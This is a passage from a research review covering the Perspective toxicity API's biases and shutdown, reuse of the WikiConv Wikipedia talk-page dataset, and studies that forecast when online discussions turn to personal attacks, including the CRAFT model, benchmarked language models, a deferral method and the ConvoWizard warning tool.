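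Another criticism is that Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a fixed version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that Jigsaw seemed to have made some updates without formal notice. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce every one.

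Perspective was also biased against some groups. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", and later studies found that it flagged African-American English too often. It rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so an apparent difference in hostility between the German and English parts of WikiConv could be a scoring error.

Jigsaw had responded to some of these problems. Dixon, Sorensen and Thain, Jigsaw's three co-authors on WikiConv, helped write the 2018 paper that reported the problem with identity terms, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce that problem. It also published descriptions of its models and advice on choosing cut-offs. Hartmann and colleagues credit Jigsaw for this and warn that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw was more open than its competitors.

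In its closure notice, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen and its own mission is changing. The notice does not address the criticisms, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models, the instructions it gave annotators and the remaining data on scores, but it does not appear to have replied publicly.

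### Can anyone repeat the analysis?

Researchers can still recalculate the deletion rates without the service, because Hua and colleagues published their Perspective scores with the data. But researchers cannot use the same classifier to extend the analysis to newer comments. Even before the closure, Perspective's current model may score comments differently from the one used in 2018, so a change in the deletion rate could come from the model rather than from Wikipedia.

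Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. Their archive includes comments from *Ex Machina* and *Conversations Gone Awry*, but not all of WikiConv. Cécillon and colleagues had already matched many of the *Ex Machina* comments to their WikiConv entries, so a researcher could compare their 2018 and 2026 scores to measure how much the model had changed.

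Researchers studying newer discussions will need another classifier. They should choose one with a fixed version, apply it to both old and new comments, and check a random sample by hand. Switching to Detoxify, a widely used open alternative, would keep some of the old problems, because its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions.

### Later uses of WikiConv

Cécillon and colleagues wanted to give programs the context that Perspective lacks. They took the human labels from *Ex Machina*, which covered isolated comments, and used WikiConv to find the conversations those comments came from. The two datasets shared only the revision number as an identifier. One revision can contain several actions, so for about 36% of the labelled messages they had to choose between candidates by comparing the wording. They kept 98% of the labelled comments, with 193,265 distinct labelled messages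 in 168,827 conversations. They left out deletions and restorations, so their collection lacks the full history of those conversations.

They also tested the 2018 Perspective scores against the human labels. The ordinary toxicity score did almost as well on personal attacks and aggression as on toxicity, which suggests that it measures abuse in general rather than a particular kind. For severe toxicity, they report high recall and a precision of only about 54%. This is odd, because a strict cut-off should miss a lot of abuse and raise few false alarms. The paper may have swapped the precision and recall columns.

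In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) used WikiConv to study what happens after moderators temporarily block an editor. They combined it with Wikipedia's public log of blocks and followed 6,026 editors who had been active for at least a month before their first block. Within six months, 30% had stopped commenting on talk pages, a third of them during the block. In the main analysis, 38.5% were blocked again within six months, although the paper's introduction gives 18%.

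Editors who write more have more chances to break the rules. To make the comparison fair, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used the record of actions to pair each repeat offender with a reformed editor who had gone on to make at least as many comments, changes and deletions. Repeat offenders tended to have longer exchanges with fewer people.

Longer blocks were not associated with less reoffending, but 30% of editors blocked for over a day quit within a month, compared with 24% of those with shorter blocks. Editors who apologised in their appeals were less likely to reoffend, and those who challenged moderators with direct questions were more likely to. Editors whose block a moderator shortened also reoffended less, even though the typical reduction was only 22 hours.

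Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil think a block works better when the blocked editor considers it fair. This is plausible, but moderators may just be good at picking out people who would have behaved well anyway. The authors say their results are correlations and advise against using their prediction models in moderation.

WikiConv also supplied training data for CRAFT, a system that forecasts personal attacks. Hua and colleagues host the data on figshare under open licences, and the reconstruction code is in the public wikidetox repository on GitHub. The *WAC Corpus*, which combines the labels and conversations, is on Zenodo.

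Cornell researchers also distribute WikiConv through ConvoKit, their open-source toolkit for analysing conversations. *WikiConv Language Dataset Processing*, a proposed ConvoKit update, was still open in January 2026. It describes many English entries with empty or trivial text and no record of any change. The developers had filtered these out and finished reprocessing the English data. They were still working on Greek, and had German, Russian and Chinese left to do. They were using the original files, so the new version will still end in July 2018.

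## Forecasting attacks as a discussion unfolds, and warning people

The program that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2018 made a single prediction after the first reply. Moderators need a system that updates its prediction with each new comment, because a discussion may show no sign of tension until the sixth or seventh. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's group at Cornell has worked on this since 2019, and none of its main follow-up papers has an author from Jigsaw. Some of the earlier connections continue through funding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a Wikimedia research award and computing credits from an academic programme for Gemma, Google's family of open models.

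### A forecast after every comment

A forecasting system estimates, after each new comment, the probability that the discussion will later derail. It triggers, meaning that it issues a warning, when the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold T. If u₁ is the first comment and uₖ the latest, the rule is:

trigger if P(derailment | u₁, …, uₖ) > T

Researchers then score the discussion as a whole. If it ends in an attack, a trigger at any earlier point counts as a correct warning. If it stays civil, a single trigger counts as a false alarm, even if the estimate drops after the next comment. A long civil discussion therefore gives the system many chances to raise a false alarm. The length of a discussion also isn't known in advance, so if the system waits for better evidence, the attack may come first.

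In 2019, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT, one of the first systems to forecast attacks as a discussion unfolds. They had only a few thousand labelled conversations, too few to train a neural network from scratch. So they first trained CRAFT to write the next comment in a conversation, using a million unlabelled conversations from WikiConv. They then replaced the part that writes comments with one that predicts attacks, and trained it on the labelled data. Without the first round of training, CRAFT did no better than guessing.

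They tested it on two datasets that researchers have used ever since. CGA-Wiki is the 2018 collection, expanded to 4,188 conversations. CGA-CMV has 6,842 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A conversation in CGA-CMV counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for being "rude or hostile to other users", and crowdworkers did not label the data. These labels reflect what moderators do in practice, but moderators miss some hostile comments, and the comments before the removed one may already be hostile.

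CRAFT correctly classified 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations and 63.4% of the Reddit ones, compared with 50% for guessing. When it correctly predicted an attack on Wikipedia, it did so an average of three comments before the attack, and at least three hours before it in more than half of these cases. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, trained CRAFT ten times from different random starting points and got an average of 64.4% on Wikipedia. Only their best run came close to the original result, so the 2019 figure was probably due in part to luck.

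Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard also tried to get earlier warnings by training a different model, BERT, on conversations cut off at earlier points. On Wikipedia, the share of correct warnings that came only one comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, and overall performance dropped slightly. Performance dropped much more on Reddit. They had to limit how far back they cut the conversations, presumably because many attacks have no early signs.

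### How accurate are the forecasts now?

Researchers had trouble comparing these systems because they tested them in different ways, and some tests assumed that the system knew how long the conversation would last. For *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Son Quoc Tran and four colleagues ran 13 models under the same rules. Their results on CGA-Wiki include these:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall (attacks predicted in time) | False positive rate |
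|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 64.8% | 70.1% | 40.5% |
| BERT-base | 66.5% | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.2% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Phi4 14B | 68.8% | 67.1% | 29.6% |
| Gemma2 9B | 69.2% | 75.3% | 36.9% |

Gemma2 9B came first, 4.4 percentage points ahead of CRAFT. The test set has about 840 conversations, which gives each score a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the top few models is unreliable. Phi4 would suit a moderator who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, and Gemma2 would suit one who mainly wants to avoid missing attacks.

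The models seem to rely heavily on the latest comment. When the researchers gave Gemma2 only that comment, its accuracy on an enlarged Reddit dataset fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%. This suggests that the model mostly detects how heated a comment is and gains relatively little from the earlier discussion.

The choice of threshold also made an unusually large difference. The researchers trained the models on each conversation as it stood just before the final comment, but tested them after every comment. They think this makes the models overestimate the risk of an attack during tense moments that later pass. In 28 of 30 training runs of the six best models, the best threshold was above 0.5, and the average was 0.65.

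The largest model in the benchmark has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested a larger model, a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, after showing it four examples. Its accuracy on CGA-Wiki was 65.1%, about the same as CRAFT's. It predicted an attack in 73.6% of the conversations, although only half contained one, which implies a false positive rate of about 58%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about what the best current models could do.

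Zhang, McKeown and Muresan did better with their own method. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote five possible continuations of a conversation, a classifier judged each one, and the majority judgment became the prediction. Its accuracy was 71.4%, but on an easier task. The system was given every comment except the last and made a single prediction about that one, whereas a forecaster on a live site does not know which comment will be the last. Accuracy was 62.5% with only the first four comments and 54.5% with only the first two. When Kim and colleagues tried a similar idea in the full comment-by-comment test, averaging the forecasts over simulated replies raised the false positive rate on CGA-Wiki from 36.7% to 46.4%.

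All these models were trained on thousands of labelled conversations, or at least applied to forums similar to those in their training data. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* says that applying models to a site without such data is heavily underexplored. *Toxicity Ahead* tries one possible approach on GitHub, in which a large language model summarises how the participants are treating each other and then makes a prediction from the summary.

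### Why people raise fewer false alarms

Kim and colleagues asked nine student volunteers to do the same task as the models, using Reddit conversations. The volunteers read one comment at a time and chose either to reveal the next or to predict an attack. After a practice round, each volunteer judged two rounds of ten conversations. Half of the conversations ended in an attack. The 2018 volunteers saw only the first two comments.

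By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2 but had a false positive rate of 15.6%, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same conversations. They predicted only 55.6% of the attacks. The volunteers judged only 45 civil conversations in each round, and raised 11 false alarms in the first and 7 in the second. The gap between the volunteers and the model looks real, but the improvement between rounds could easily be chance.

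On average, the volunteers triggered when the model estimated the risk at 0.61, while the model itself triggered at 0.72, so the volunteers were not simply slower to see danger. The estimated risk then fell after 61% of the model's triggers but only 24% of the volunteers'. Kim and colleagues conclude that people can tell when tension is about to pass. This is plausible, but part of the difference may be a statistical effect. The model triggers when its estimate is unusually high, and an unusually high estimate tends to fall next time whatever happens in the discussion. The volunteers didn't use that estimate to decide when to trigger.

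The researchers used this idea to build a deferral method. When Gemma2's estimate exceeds the threshold, a second model writes ten possible next comments, and Gemma2 estimates the risk after each. If at least eight bring the estimate back to the threshold or below, the system waits for the real reply before deciding. In one Wikipedia discussion about Kepler's third law, an editor deleted a colleague's new section and said they hoped this would not seem confrontational. Gemma2's estimate exceeded the threshold, but all ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The colleague disagreed politely, and the discussion stayed civil.

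Kim and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones on the enlarged Reddit dataset:

| Decision method | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Deferral after simulated replies | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Deferral at random | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Higher threshold, chosen using the test answers | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

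The deferral method cut false alarms by more than a fifth but missed more attacks. Raising the threshold instead gives the same false positive rate, with recall 1.6 points lower than the deferral method's. This comparison slightly favors the higher threshold, because the researchers chose it knowing the answers. Even so, simulating replies offers a modest advantage for the extra computing it needs.

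On CGA-Wiki the benefit was smaller still. Kim and colleagues report that the false positive rate fell from 36.7% to 35.3% and recall fell from 75.4% to 71.6%. The lower rates do not fit the 69.2% accuracy they report for the method, which would require a false positive rate of about 33%. Whichever false positive rate is correct, a well-chosen threshold did at least as well as the method.

The likely reason is that the 2018 team's filtering for civility left few quarrels that flare up and then die down. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard ran a toxicity classifier on both datasets and found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9% of the Reddit conversations but only 0.1% of the Wikipedia ones. Real talk pages presumably contain more such quarrels than CGA-Wiki does, so the method might help more on Wikipedia itself than it did in this test.

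### What these error rates would mean in practice

Half the conversations in these datasets derail, far more than on a real site, and this changes what a warning is worth. Suppose that a moderator runs Gemma2 on 10,000 discussions and that 1% of them will derail. This rate is only an assumption. With the recall and false positive rate from CGA-Wiki, the result would be:

| | Derail | Stay civil | Total |
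|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 75 | 3,653 | 3,728 |
| No warning | 25 | 6,247 | 6,272 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 49 in every 50 warnings would be false, and a discussion with a warning would be only twice as likely to derail as the average discussion. For half the warnings to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.8%.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because the civil conversations in CGA-Wiki come from the same talk pages as the attacks and are similar in length, whereas many ordinary discussions are shorter and calmer. A moderator could also set a higher threshold and accept more missed attacks. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil recommended this in 2019, but said more work was needed to find out whether missing more attacks was acceptable.

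Deferral also looks better when attacks are rare. In the balanced Reddit data, the method misses about one extra attack for every false alarm it avoids. If only 1% of 10,000 discussions derailed, the same rates would mean about 750 fewer false alarms and 8 more missed attacks. That would be a good trade for most moderators, though they would still face more than 2,600 false alarms.

### Warning people while they write

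A warning may still be useful if it places little burden on the recipient. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, tested this with ConvoWizard, a browser extension that shows CRAFT's forecasts to people writing on ChangeMyView. When someone starts a reply, the extension shows whether the discussion is already tense. It then checks the draft every five seconds and shows whether the new text would raise or lower the estimated risk.

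In the study's first phase, people used the full tool for 30 days, and 47 of them completed a survey at the end. The second phase lasted 60 days, and 14 people finished it. In this phase, ConvoWizard randomly showed or withheld its feedback for each Reddit post, so the researchers could compare each person's behaviour with and without it. They matched replies by the same person in discussions with similar risk, which gave 334 pairs.

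In risky discussions, people spent an average of 189.5 seconds on a reply with the feedback and 174.2 seconds without it, an increase of 9%. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people reflected more. But the average also rose in discussions that were not risky, from 124.3 to 133.4 seconds, or 7%. That increase was not statistically significant, but because it was similar in size, people may have spent some of the extra time just reading the display.

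The changes in wording were also small. In risky discussions, drafts tended to become slightly riskier as people wrote without the feedback and slightly less risky with it. Since CRAFT both supplied the feedback and measured the result, this may only show that people learned to satisfy the program. One participant reported rewording a reply until the warning colour disappeared. Questions made up 20.4% of people's sentences with the feedback, compared with 15.3% without it. The additional questions may not all be an improvement, since direct questions were among the warning signs in the 2018 study.

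The researchers did not test whether the feedback reduced attacks. More than three quarters of participants found the tool at least somewhat useful, and 54% thought it had stopped them posting something they would have regretted. However, 62% said false alarms were a common problem, and one said that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension". This is unsurprising, since CRAFT's false positive rate on Reddit was about 50% in its original test. The participants had volunteered for a study about civility, so other users might be less patient.

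### Moderators and a commercial version

Moderators could use forecasts to decide which discussions to watch. In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) interviewed Wikipedia moderators and found that some already step into discussions before anyone breaks the rules, with little technical or social support. Watching live discussions takes a lot of time, so the researchers thought a program might help. They built a prototype and showed it to the moderators, who identified strengths and drawbacks that the researchers treated as guidance for further development. The study explored how such a tool might fit into moderators' work but did not measure whether it prevented attacks.

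In May 2022, Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, announced a pop-up reminder that uses predictive technology to encourage constructive conversations (Nextdoor, 2022). Kim and colleagues cite it as a real-world deployment of conversational forecasting. Nextdoor also has a separate Kindness Reminder, which asks people to reconsider a potentially harmful comment before they post it and, since 2023, has used generative AI to suggest a revised wording. Any success of the Kindness Reminder would not show that forecasts work, because it reacts to what a person has just written.

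### Could warnings discourage legitimate disagreement?

Communities differ in what they consider civil, and a heated argument about something important can look like a quarrel. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that warnings could discourage people from disagreeing at all, or push them to soften a justified complaint. The harm would be worse if the program made more mistakes when judging the language of groups that already struggle to be heard.

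The researchers respond that ConvoWizard only provides information. It cannot delete a comment or ban anyone, and they worded its messages to describe tension without assigning blame or telling people what to do. They also ran the study with ChangeMyView's moderators and suggest that each community should decide whether to use such a tool. To keep trolls from using the warnings as a guide to provoking people, they admitted only users with a history on the forum. They still think that the potential harms need more research and that future tools should explain their warnings.

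This addresses the concern about automated censorship better than the concern that people will censor themselves. In the survey, 62% of participants said they were less likely to join a discussion that they suspected would turn uncivil, so a false alarm from a tool they trust could keep them out of a discussion that would have stayed civil. The main analysis can't show whether this happens, because it compares how people wrote their replies, not how often they abandoned them.

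The risk is greater when a moderator gets the warning, because a moderator has the power to act on it. Schluger and colleagues consider that someone might shut down a discussion or blame its participants for something they have not yet done. They argue that this danger justifies care but not inaction, because waiting for attacks also harms users and moderators, and "the status quo is not a neutral ethical choice". Their argument reasonably supports research, but with error rates like those on CGA-Wiki, it does not justify letting a moderator penalise anyone based on a forecast.
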